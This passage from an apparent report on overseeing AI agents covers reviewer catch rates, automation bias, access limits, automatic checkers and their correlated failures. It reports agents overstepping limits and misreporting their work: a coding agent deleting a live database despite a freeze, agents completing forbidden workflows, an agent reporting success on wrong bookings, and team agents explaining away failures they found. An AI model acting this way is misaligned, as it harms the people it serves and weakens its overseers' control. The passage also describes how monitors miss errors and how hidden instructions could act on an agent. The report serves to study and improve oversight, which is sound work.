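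Data protection law closes much of the gap for decisions about people, but it does not protect companies. If an online marketplace's fixed rule wrongly suspends a small company's account just before Christmas, the company has no rights under Article 22, even if the suspension bankrupts it. Article 22 probably did not cover HMRC's £2 mistakes in pensioners' tax either, because each was too small to count as a significant decision, although the mistakes may have affected millions of people.

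Having a person involved does not make a decision lawful. Robodebt's income averaging had no basis in Australian benefits law, and a debt calculated that way would still have been invalid if an official had signed it. HMRC staff made the Child Benefit suspensions themselves, and most were still wrong. An organisation has to check that its rule is lawful before it asks whether a person or an AI agent should apply it.

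A sensible policy would apply the duties in Articles 14 and 26 to any agent that makes consequential decisions about people, whether or not it counts as AI. For a reflex agent this should take little work, because staff can read its rules and easily explain its behaviour. The duty to suspend a system that endangers people's rights could have made a large difference in Michigan, where the agency kept making automatic findings for more than a year after a judge had thrown one out.

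## Whether a human reviewer will catch the agent's mistakes

Even when the law requires a person to review an agent's actions, that person may miss a bad one. The share of wrong actions that a reviewer stops is the *catch rate*. If the shop's agent proposes 20 wrong refunds in a week and the employee who approves refunds stops 5 of them, the catch rate is 25% and the shop pays the other 15. An organisation that relies on approval needs a rough idea of its own catch rate, because experiments in 2026 found rates from 14% to 76%.

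### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs enough time, competence and information, a judgement that doesn't simply follow the agent's, and the power to refuse.

A reviewer who has to check 400 refunds in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, even without breaks. That is enough time to read a complaint but not to phone the courier.

A competent reviewer is one who could do the task without the agent. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers six small tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden defect that the automatic checks missed. The programmers knew those checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects (39%). Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.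 Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Reviewers also need to know what an action will do, but approval requests often show only a technical command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in that file.

Sometimes the problem lies in a step before the one the reviewer is asked to approve. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file called report.csv, then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The request looks harmless because the recipient is allowed and the file name is unremarkable.

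In one experiment, 80 volunteers each reviewed twelve requests from an AI agent, half of them unsafe. Volunteers who saw only a short description approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Those who saw the exact details of the action approved 43%, and those who also saw the user's original instructions and a full log approved 33%. A fourth group saw the same facts as the third, organised around the action's consequence (for example, a statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows). This group approved 24%, although the improvement over the plain log could be due to chance. With more information, volunteers took longer to decide and refused slightly more of the harmless requests. The typical decision took 16 seconds with the short description and 33 with the fullest screen.

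Making the reviewer independent of the agent is harder. Michigan's investigators repeated many of MiDAS's mistakes because they used the same logic trees. A reviewer who reads the agent's conclusion before forming their own can also repeat its mistakes.

Reviewers need to be able to refuse more than a single request, because an agent that is denied one action may try another way to reach the same result. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends letting users rule out a whole approach as well as deny one action.

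### Anthropic's test of approval prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked users for permission before running commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that compared these permission prompts with an automatic check. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, which did not run even if the tester approved it.

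The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only six commands that the check had allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

People caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automatic check's catch rate stayed level. Boredom is the obvious explanation, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

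The 13.6% may not carry over to other workplaces. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a bad command would have had no consequences for them, and developers protecting their own work may be more careful. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than usual. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the result is an average across people and doesn't show which reviewers would catch most errors.

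Anthropic was also testing its own product, shortly before making the automatic check the default. It does not report how many safe commands the testers and the check would have blocked in the experiment, which matters because a check that blocked everything would score 100%.

Still, the gap is too large for these objections to explain easily. Even if developers working on their own code caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would catch only 54%. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, but the difference again favours the automatic check.

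In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic suggests that many are clicking through by reflex. The figure alone doesn't show this, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were safe. The experiment is much better evidence. Many users avoid the prompts altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

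Users treat plans differently, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents for approval. This suggests that people read plans and disagree with some of them, but 39% is not the rate at which they catch mistakes, because some rejections must be matters of preference. Even after these results, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Why catch rates vary so much

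People did considerably better in an independent experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people who do not work in software to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 participants whose approval was needed for every action stopped 60% of the overreaching ones. Nearly all of them allowed one of the seven, a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, perhaps because they found it helpful. Excluding that call, they stopped 68%.

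| Experiment | What people reviewed | How common the errors were | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A coding agent's commands | One per session | 14% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | A coding agent's finished code | Hidden defects in two of six tasks | 39% |
| Yan | An assistant's everyday actions | Seven of 18 | 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues | An office agent's requests | Six of 12 | 45% to 76%, depending on the screen |

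These experiments differ in many ways, but people caught more errors where errors were common. Research on breast screening suggests that they caught more partly because errors were common. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* used 758 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. In ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, radiologists had found 61% of those cancers. When radiologists read the same images in the study, without AI, they found 81%. However, they correctly cleared only 67% of the healthy women, compared with 98% in ordinary screening.

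An experiment in which the agent makes many mistakes is therefore likely to overstate how well reviewers would catch them at work. If an agent gets 1% of its actions wrong, the reviewer sees about 99 correct actions for every mistake. Despite its flaws, Anthropic's experiment is closer to that ratio than the others in the table.

Reviewers can misjudge how well they are doing, so their performance needs to be measured directly. Among the programmers who missed a hidden defect, 79% rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. Yan's participants felt about equally in control under all three permission systems tested, although one let through far more unrequested actions than the others. Better displays can also make confidence a less reliable guide to accuracy. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new screen for checking an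 agent's work that helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not make them meaningfully more accurate.

### Automation bias

Researchers in aviation first described automation bias decades before language models existed. Ghanem draws on a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that it affects experts as well as novices, and that training and instructions do little to prevent it. People monitored a machine less closely when it was consistently reliable than when its reliability varied.

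Recent experiments have found that wrong AI suggestions can greatly reduce doctors' accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes one in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of images rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were wrong far more often than a real system's, and no patient depended on the result, so these figures show that AI can mislead radiologists but not how often it does so at work.

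A reviewer can also rely too much on an AI that raises no alarm. In a small study of ten British breast-screening readers, also covered by Sánchez, the typical reader working alone found 71% of the cancers that the AI had missed, but only 39% when using the AI.

Training may not be enough to prevent this. In another trial, 44 doctors who had each completed a 20-hour course on AI reasoned less accurately when a chatbot's advice contained deliberate errors. Every doctor had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the training helped a little. The same wrong advice harmed doctors' accuracy by a similar amount when researchers attributed it to a human expert.

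Doctors don't always copy what an AI gives them. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics, where researchers looked for signs that doctors were adopting a chatbot's assessments. They found no systematic difference between the clinical notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help and doctors who didn't. This suggests that doctors weren't routinely copying the chatbot, but it doesn't show what they would do when the chatbot was wrong.

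### Habit and loss of skill

Reviewing an agent's work for months may make a person worse at reviewing it. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because operators of a better machine get less practice and are less prepared when it fails. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the same is happening to people who oversee AI agents. It is a position paper, but some evidence from workplaces supports its argument.

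*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. They also wrote 22% fewer comments. Over the same months, approval of human-written code in the same projects fell, so reviewers were not just becoming more lenient in general.

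The agents' code may have improved, in which case approving more of it was sensible. Yu and colleagues did not measure quality directly, so they could not rule this out. They think habit is the more likely explanation, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. But a reviewer also has less to comment on when the code is good, so this evidence is only suggestive.

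The most direct evidence of lost skill comes from four Polish clinics that introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. Sánchez recounts that researchers compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before and the three months after it arrived. The share in which experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The comparison was not randomised, so a change in the patients could explain some of the fall. If the effect is real, a clinic that relies on its doctors to notice when the AI fails has a weaker safeguard than it had before introducing the AI.

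### Where radiologists with AI did better

The best evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from breast screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to screening with AI or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. Radiologists with AI found 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% for two radiologists without it. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. Radiologists also had to do 44% fewer readings with AI, according to Sánchez.

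The radiologists had a different job from someone approving an agent's commands, because they still read the mammograms themselves and made the decisions. The AI sent each examination to one radiologist or two, depending on the estimated risk, so specialists spent more of their time on the difficult cases. It also marked suspicious areas, which a radiologist could check by looking at that part of the image.

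The trial counted the cancers that radiologists and AI found together. This is strong evidence for combining them in this way, but it does not show what share of the AI's mistakes the radiologists corrected.

The advantage may disappear when advice is harder to check. In a trial described by Sánchez, 50 doctors worked through complicated written cases. Those with access to GPT-4, an older language model, scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, so the doctors may not have been able to tell when the model was right, although the trial did not test this explanation.

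Even in mammography, results depend on how the AI is set up and used. In the study where half the images showed cancer, AI support reduced the share of cancers that radiologists found from 81% to 75%, though it also reduced false alarms. The AI had been set up for ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a different arrangement, the ScreenTrustCAD trial, in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. Examinations that the AI rated as high-risk went to a group discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged them. This worked better than conventional reading, and the AI's mistakes could not influence the radiologists' first judgement.

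Supervision can help outside medicine too. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied web pages designed to manipulate people, for example with hidden terms or misleading default choices. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the tricks when supervising an agent. But they focused on the path the agent had chosen and noticed less of the rest of the page.

### When a reviewer makes a bad system look safe

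Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that rules requiring human review can do harm by creating a false sense of security, because people often fail to correct an algorithm's errors. The rules help agencies justify using a flawed system they might otherwise have rejected, and let them avoid responsibility for the harm it does.

In Michigan, for example, the agency could truthfully have said that investigators took part in thousands of its fraud cases, yet nearly half of the findings in those cases were wrong. A claimant who heard that a trained person had examined the case would reasonably have expected a more reliable finding.

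The case also shows the limits of Green's argument. The computer alone was wrong about twice as often, so the investigators may have prevented some false accusations. A weak reviewer can be better than none, provided nobody treats the review as a reason to use a worse system or drop other safeguards. An organisation should show that its reviewers catch errors before it cites their review as a reason to deploy the agent. If the system was bad to begin with, the organisation should hold the accountable owner responsible, not the employee who clicked "approve".

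### How to measure review

Ghanem lists seven conditions for effective review and suggests signs that show whether an organisation meets each one.

| Condition | What to check |
|---|---|
| Competence | The share of planted errors a reviewer catches without the agent's help |
| Time | Typical review time compared with the time available, and the length of the queue |
| Information | Whether decision records are missing evidence the reviewer needed |
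| Judgement before seeing the agent's answer | How often reviewers record their own view first, and how often it differs from the agent's |
| Vigilance | The share of planted errors caught over time, and overrides compared with the agent's known error rate |
| Independence from the team that builds or runs the agent | Reporting lines and conflicts of interest |
| Power to stop the agent | How long it takes to halt the agent in a drill |

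Planting errors is the most direct way to measure how many mistakes a reviewer catches. The shop could occasionally add refunds it knows are wrong to the approval queue and count how many the employee stops. The software would need to block these refunds even if the employee approves them. The planted errors should resemble the agent's real mistakes, including the subtle ones, or the test will only show that employees can spot obvious errors.

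The shop needs to plant a fair number of errors. If employees catch 30 of 50, the true catch rate is probably between 46% and 72%. If they catch six of ten, it could be anywhere from 31% to 83%. Planting many errors at once would give a result sooner, but it would make employees more alert, as it did the radiologists, so it is better to spread the errors over several weeks and combine the results from different reviewers.

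Override rates are easier to collect, but they are of little use until the organisation knows how often the agent is wrong. Suppose a careful investigation of a random sample shows that 2% of the agent's proposed refunds are mistaken. A batch of 1,000 should then contain about 20 mistakes. An employee who rejects only four refunds has caught at most about a fifth of them. One who rejects 20 may have caught them all or may have rejected 20 valid claims, so someone has to check a sample of the rejections too.

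Response times can reveal reviews that nobody could have done properly, such as a ten-page contract approved in four seconds. The programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although fixing a defect also takes time. Organisations should measure active reading time rather than the wait for an answer. In Yu and colleagues' data, the typical wait grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because the work sat in a queue for longer, while reviewers made fewer comments.

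Hsu and colleagues propose using these measurements to classify AI agents in banks. An agent would count as working under human approval only if the logs show that reviewers take time over its proposals, sometimes edit them and sometimes reject them. If reviewers accept everything by reflex, the bank would have to classify the agent as more autonomous, regardless of its settings. This would stop a bank from claiming credit for human approval just because its software includes an approval step.

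### How to improve it

Reviewers can record their own judgement before they see the agent's. The shop's employee would read the complaint and the order, choose "refund" or "refuse", and only then see what the agent proposed. Ghanem cites experiments in which designs like this reduced over-reliance on AI, but treats the benefit for people reviewing an AI's work as a hypothesis that still needs testing. Judging each case first also takes nearly as long as doing the job without the agent. That would defeat the purpose of using an agent for small refunds, so the shop might use this method only for large refunds and a random sample of the rest.

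Reviewing a plan instead of every step gives people fewer decisions and more context for each. An employee who sees "email all 4,000 customers about the recall" can ask whether only 300 of them bought the recalled kettle. That mistake would be harder to spot in 4,000 separate requests to send an email. But the agent may depart from the plan, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. Organisations therefore need a check that compares the agent's actions with the plan and stops the agent if they differ.

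Showing people fewer prompts is not enough by itself to make them catch more mistakes. Yan had one group of participants set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They saw 11 prompts on average instead of 18, but they approved 67% of the unrequested actions that reached them, compared with 40% for people who reviewed every action. The groups were not fully randomised, and the rules affected which actions each person saw, but the result provides no evidence that people automatically use the time they save to check more carefully.

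Reviewers should find out what they missed. The programmers fixed 28% of hidden defects in their first round of tasks and 51% in the second, after seeing their earlier results. Practice may explain part of the improvement. A single warning seems to wear off quickly. The programmers caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task with an obvious failure, but one of 11 when a correct task came in between. These samples are small, but the results are a reason to plant errors regularly instead of once a year.

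Yu et al. and Mitchell et al. recommend rotating reviewers so that nobody spends too long on the same agent. Rotation can also put people in jobs they do not know well enough, as HMRC found when it relied on inexperienced temporary staff. Scheduled practice without the agent addresses the loss of skill more directly. The shop's reviewers could handle one morning's complaints a week themselves, which would also give the shop a human error rate to compare with the agent's.

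Even after all this, some reviewers will miss most errors, particularly when the errors are rare and the work is dull. In that case, the organisation should choose a form of oversight based on the catch rate it has measured. It will also need a safeguard that does not depend on human attention. An automatic check is the obvious option, though it may miss the agent's errors if both use similar models.

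## Limits and automatic checks that work without a person watching

A shop that cannot count on its employees to catch wrong refunds can still limit the damage. The table lists five ways to do this, roughly from strongest to weakest. Removing the agent's access makes a harmful action impossible, while a checking program has to recognise each mistake.

| Method | At the shop | What can still go wrong |
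|---|---|---|
| Remove the ability | The agent cannot change customers' details or its own limits | It misuses the access it needs for the job |
| Cap it | It can pay at most $50 a refund and $60,000 a day | It pays 1,200 wrong refunds of $50 |
| Make it reversible | Refunds wait an hour before the money moves | Nothing detects the error within the hour |
| Stop it | Payments halt if refunds reach three times the usual rate | Slow, steady losses never trigger the halt |
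| Check it | Another program compares each refund with the order | The checker makes the same mistake as the agent |

### Why an instruction is not a limit

If the shop sets a $50 refund limit in the payment system, the limit applies whatever the agent does. If the shop only tells the agent never to refund more than $50, the agent has to interpret that instruction. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls rules in a prompt "Pretty Please" requests, which guide a model but do not guarantee that it complies.

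Ghanem describes a 2025 incident in which a coding agent deleted a live database even though its user had declared a freeze on changes. The data survived because the platform had kept a snapshot. The vendor then made three changes that do not rely on the agent obeying an instruction. It separated development data from live data, improved its rollback and added a planning mode in which the agent cannot act.

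*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) compared the two approaches in tests designed to provoke violations. When the prompt listed the tools a model was allowed to use, models still chose unauthorised ones in 4% to 37% of cases, depending on the model. When the system hid the unauthorised tools from the model, the rate was zero by design.

An agent may also break a rule because it lacks a fact. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes an employee who asks an agent to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One of the three files is a staff-planning document that only HR and managers may see, but nothing the agent can read shows this. In 60 cases of this kind, each of the five models tested carried out between 54 and 59 forbidden actions. An instruction to respect confidentiality doesn't identify the confidential file. A filing system that refuses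 to share the document would prevent the mistake, if someone has labelled it correctly.

### Removing and capping abilities

The basic security principle is *least privilege*, which means giving an agent only the tools and data its task requires. For example, IMDA suggests that a coding assistant with current software documentation may not need to search the web. It also recommends preventing users from giving an agent more authority than they have themselves. An employee who can approve refunds of up to $100 could not then set up an agent that approves refunds of $500.

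Some agents need broad abilities. A coding agent, for example, has to run programs, and nobody can list all the safe ones in advance. An organisation can let it work in an isolated environment, such as a copy of the system with no live data and no network connection. Someone has to test the isolation, because Anthropic's test agents reached real companies through a connection left open by mistake.

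*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) recommends nesting several barriers around an agent. The innermost confines the running program, and others restrict its access to files and the network, how often it can call other systems and how much it can spend. If the agent gets through one barrier, the next still limits the harm. Huang and Zhou note that each restriction also makes the agent less capable, so the aim is to confine it as tightly as possible while still letting it do its job.

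Caps can limit the agent's remaining abilities by the size of a single action, the total for a day or the number of actions in a minute. Permissions can also expire. If the shop raises the refund limit for a product recall, the higher limit should lapse automatically when the recall ends, so nobody has to remember to lower it.

Caps have to apply to all agents combined as well as to each one. Ten agents with a limit of $60,000 each could lose $600,000 in a day if they shared a fault. Hsu and colleagues also recommend limiting how far a failure can spread from one agent to others.

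### A payroll agent

One of IMDA's case studies combines several of these limits. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. The agent calculates salaries and government contributions, checks expense claims and account details, and pays the staff.

Before each monthly run, the Human Resources director issues a digital credential that covers only that run. It specifies which employee records the agent may use, the contribution rates, which expenses are eligible and up to what amount, and the maximum for the combined bank transfer, which is the total of base salaries plus a margin. If salaries came to $500,000 and the margin was 5%, the agent could not send more than $525,000.

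The agent never sees identity numbers, salaries or bank details. A protected area of the hardware keeps this data, does the calculations that involve it, and gives the agent only reference codes and the reasons for any flags. Because the agent doesn't have anyone's bank details, a hostile instruction hidden in an expense claim cannot make it reveal them. The same hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks any action the credential doesn't allow. It also logs each step, including blocked ones, in a tamper-proof record.

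A named person sets the limits every month, but nobody approves individual payments. Ghanem calls this a pre-authorised envelope and recommends it when decisions have to be made faster than a person can review them.

The design still depends on the director's figures. If the director enters the wrong contribution rate, the hardware will enforce it for every employee. An invalid expense claim could also get through if it fell within the permitted categories and amounts. IMDA's account shows how to build such limits, but it gives no error rates, so it doesn't show how well they have worked.

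### Reversing and stopping

An organisation should test a backup by restoring from it, and keep it where the agent cannot delete it. The time a restore takes also matters. Ghanem's envelope includes only actions that the organisation can undo within a time it can tolerate. A shop might manage for an afternoon without its order history, but a hospital could not wait that long for its medication records.

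A holding period is useful only if something checks the action before the period ends. If the shop delays refunds by an hour and nobody is working at 2 a.m., night-time refunds just arrive an hour late. Automatic expiry avoids this problem because the action reverses itself. For example, the shop's fraud agent could freeze an account for 24 hours, after which the freeze ends unless an employee extends it.

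An automatic cut-off halts an agent when it crosses a threshold. IMDA suggests alerts for attempts at unauthorised access and for too many repeated tool calls within a set time. Ghanem argues that the mechanism that stops an agent should not depend on the same models as the agent, because an attacker who compromises those models also compromises every check that runs on them. A simple fixed-rule program can stop the agent instead, but a person still has to choose its thresholds and take responsibility for them.

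Stopping abruptly can cause new errors. If the refund agent halts after paying a customer but before recording the payment, it may pay again when it restarts. A better safe state would be to finish or cancel the current refund, queue new complaints and tell the manager. For agents that run without approval, Hsu and colleagues want evidence that the system can halt dangerous actions, limit the damage, preserve important data and recover. They argue that an agent with a well-tested safe state may be less risky than one that hands over to an unreliable person.

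The organisation also has to decide what happens when the agent asks for approval and nobody answers. IMDA recommends refusing by default when human supervisors are unreachable or when the agent attempts a new kind of action that no approval policy covers. Huang and Zhou describe a gate that would work with this rule. It blocks actions on a forbidden list, allows those on a low-risk list, and sends the rest to a person. Under IMDA's rule, the agent could not take those remaining actions until that person approved them.

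An agent should not refuse to act by default when doing nothing is dangerous. For example, an agent that controls a cooling pump should keep the pump running if it loses contact with its operators.

### Checking with fixed rules

Having another program judge each action is the weakest of the five methods. The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed such a checkpoint in July 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026). Before a financial company's agent could carry out any decision, a system would assess the action and confirm that the agent had declared it and had authority for it. The proposal is not binding guidance.

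A checker can be a reflex agent or a learning agent, such as a second language model. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested fixed rules on simulated airline customer service. The booking software carried out any properly formed request, even one that broke the airline's policy, such as cancelling an ineligible booking. With GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheaper model, 78% of failures produced no error message, so the agent could report success while the booking was wrong.

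The researchers added four short programs that compared each proposed change with the airline's records and blocked any change that broke a rule. The share of tasks completed correctly rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a larger repeat of the test gave almost the same improvement. With the newer GPT-5.2, the share rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers did not repeat that test.

In one task, a customer gave false information to get a forbidden cancellation. The agents handled this correctly in all 16 attempts with the checks in place, but in at most one of 16 without them. The checking program used the booking record instead of the customer's claims.

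The rules varied widely in accuracy. A review of the blocked actions found that the cancellation rule was right all 161 times, but 40 of the 42 changes blocked by a baggage rule were legitimate. Blocking a wrong action doesn't ensure that the agent finds the right one. In one task, the agent kept triggering the same block and never completed the job.

Reddy and colleagues set their checks to let an action through if the checking program crashed. That avoids needless blocks in an experiment, but when a payment cannot be recovered, a company should have a crash block it. They also found that these checks add little when the underlying software already enforces the policy. A company that controls its own booking software should put the rule there.

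Fixed rules cover only cases that their writers foresaw and that can be decided from the records. A rule can check whether an order is 20 days old, but not whether a customer's illness justifies an exception to the deadline. It also cannot detect when the policy itself is wrong, as MiDAS's wage averaging was.

### Checking with a second model

A learned checker can cover cases that nobody wrote a rule for. IMDA says such checkers can work best for risks that are hard to define, such as harmful content, which takes many forms. They can also do much better than people. Anthropic's automatic check, for example, blocked 89% of dangerous commands. But a learned checker may miss an error for the same reason that the agent made it.

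How often this happens is disputed. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 language models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A different kind of checker may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised judging models and found that their errors were correlated.

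*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports more encouraging results. When three leading models from different companies checked agents' work, their errors overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding. These results probably differ from the less encouraging ones partly because the studies used different tasks and measured overlap differently. An organisation therefore has to measure how often its agent and checker fail together, rather than assume that the two are independent or that they aren't.

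### How many errors get past both

Ghanem gives a formula for this, based on earlier work on software reliability. For each case, such as a particular complaint, let *b* be the chance that the agent makes an error and *t* the chance that the checker misses that error. If the two fail independently on any given case, the share of all cases in which an error gets past both is the average of *b* × *t*:

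**escape rate = average *b* × average *t* + covariance of *b* and *t***

The covariance measures whether *b* and *t* rise and fall together. It is zero if the cases that are hard for the agent are no harder than usual for the checker, and positive if the same cases are hard for both.

Suppose the refund agent is wrong 2% of the time, and the checker misses 10% of errors unrelated to this agent. If the two fail independently, 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002, so 0.2% of refunds are wrong and get through. If the checker instead misses 40% of this agent's errors, 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.008, so 0.8% get through. The difference, 0.006, is the covariance of their failures. At 1,000 refunds a day, the shop would pay eight wrong refunds instead of two.

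This could happen if 100 out of 1,000 complaints were unusual, and the agent got 20 of those wrong and all the ordinary ones right. The checker might miss 40% of errors in unusual complaints but under 7% in ordinary ones. That averages out at 10%, so a supplier could truthfully advertise the checker as catching 90% of errors. It would still miss eight of the agent's 20 errors, because all of them are in unusual complaints.

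Ghanem proposes dividing the checker's miss rate on the agent's own errors by its miss rate on errors from elsewhere. Here the ratio is 40% ÷ 10% = 4, and a ratio of 1 would indicate independence. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also recommends measuring how often a checker accepts the agent's actual errors, because a checker with high overall accuracy can still accept many of them.

The measurement takes work because people have to find the agent's errors without relying on the checker, and an agent that is wrong 2% of the time makes about 100 errors in 5,000 refunds. Ghanem recommends calculating the ratio separately for each type of error and repeating the measurement whenever either model changes. A checker could be independent of the agent on miscalculated amounts but share its mistakes about which customers are entitled to a refund.

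Buying the checker from another company may help, but different companies' models learn from much of the same public text, so they may make the same mistakes. Ghanem cites an experiment in which a majority vote among three AI-written programs cut average failures from about 387 to 131. In another, combining five programs gave less than half the improvement that would have resulted if their errors had been independent.

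Giving the checker different evidence is often more promising. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that two models can agree because both rely on the same outdated source. If the shop's agent and checker read only the customer's complaint, a convincing lie may fool them both. A checker that looks up the courier's delivery record might discover that the kettle arrived intact.

A more accurate checker can also let fewer errors through, even if it is no more independent. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compared two ways of using pairs of models to judge factual claims. Reading the models' internal activity instead of their written answers cut the share of false claims that both accepted from 13.3% to 9.1%. Each model made fewer errors, although the two models' errors were at least as correlated as they were with written answers.

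### Teams of agents

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that dividing a job among several agents often weakens the checks on it. They asked Claude models to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. No program could meet both goals on the data provided, so the result showed which goal the agents put first.

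In some runs, a single agent did the whole job, and in others, a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams than for the single agent. With Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point. On another task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview's three-point gap was the smallest of the five models. Testing one agent alone, or a team on a different task, is therefore a poor guide to how a team will behave.

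Agents in teams mostly kept to their own parts. They were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, and so less likely to discover that it missed sick patients. When they did discover this, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to another agent. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility when people do it. On the sepsis task, differences in testing, discovering and fixing problems statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents. The link was weaker on the news task.

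Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task but was unreliable overall. The most dependable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole system before dividing the work, then make one coding agent responsible for meeting it, with authority to change any file. This brought most teams close to the single agent's results, though Opus 4.6 teams still scored eight points lower on the news task.

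The study covers only Claude models, and cautious behaviour raises its safety scores. For example, a program that treated every patient would catch all the sepsis cases, but at four times the target cost. The remedy is also meant only to make a team as safe as one agent, which may not be safe enough.

If a shop uses one agent to read complaints, another to calculate refunds and a third to pay them, the study suggests making one agent responsible for the whole process. The shop should also have a fixed-rule check that compares each payment with the original order, because each agent might act as if another had already made that comparison.

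## Choosing between approval, supervision, audit and unattended operation

Limits and automatic checks do not prevent every error, so an organisation has to decide what people should do about the rest. It should decide separately for each kind of action, and only after setting the limits, because a limit can change the answer. For example, a payment that nobody can recover may need approval, but it may not if the organisation holds it for a day and checks the supplier's bank details.

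Where the law requires a person to decide or review, that requirement sets the minimum level of oversight. Beyond that, the choice depends on how bad an error would be, whether a person has time to check the agent's work, and whether that person would notice the error.

### Five criteria for each action

Ghanem proposes a rule that sets the most independence an agent may have for each action. It was written for software security but works elsewhere. It uses five criteria:

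- **Consequence:** how severe the harm would be if the action were wrong.
- **Reversibility:** whether anyone can undo it, and how quickly.
- **Time:** whether the decision must come sooner than a competent person could review it.
- **Verifiability:** whether a check exists that is independent of the agent.
- **Hostile exposure:** whether an attacker can influence what the agent sees.

The accountable owner decides what counts as "high" or "low" on each.

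| Most independence allowed | Conditions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unattended operation (L4) | Harm is low, undoing is automatic and fast, an independent check exists, and exposure to attackers is low | Ranking security alerts |
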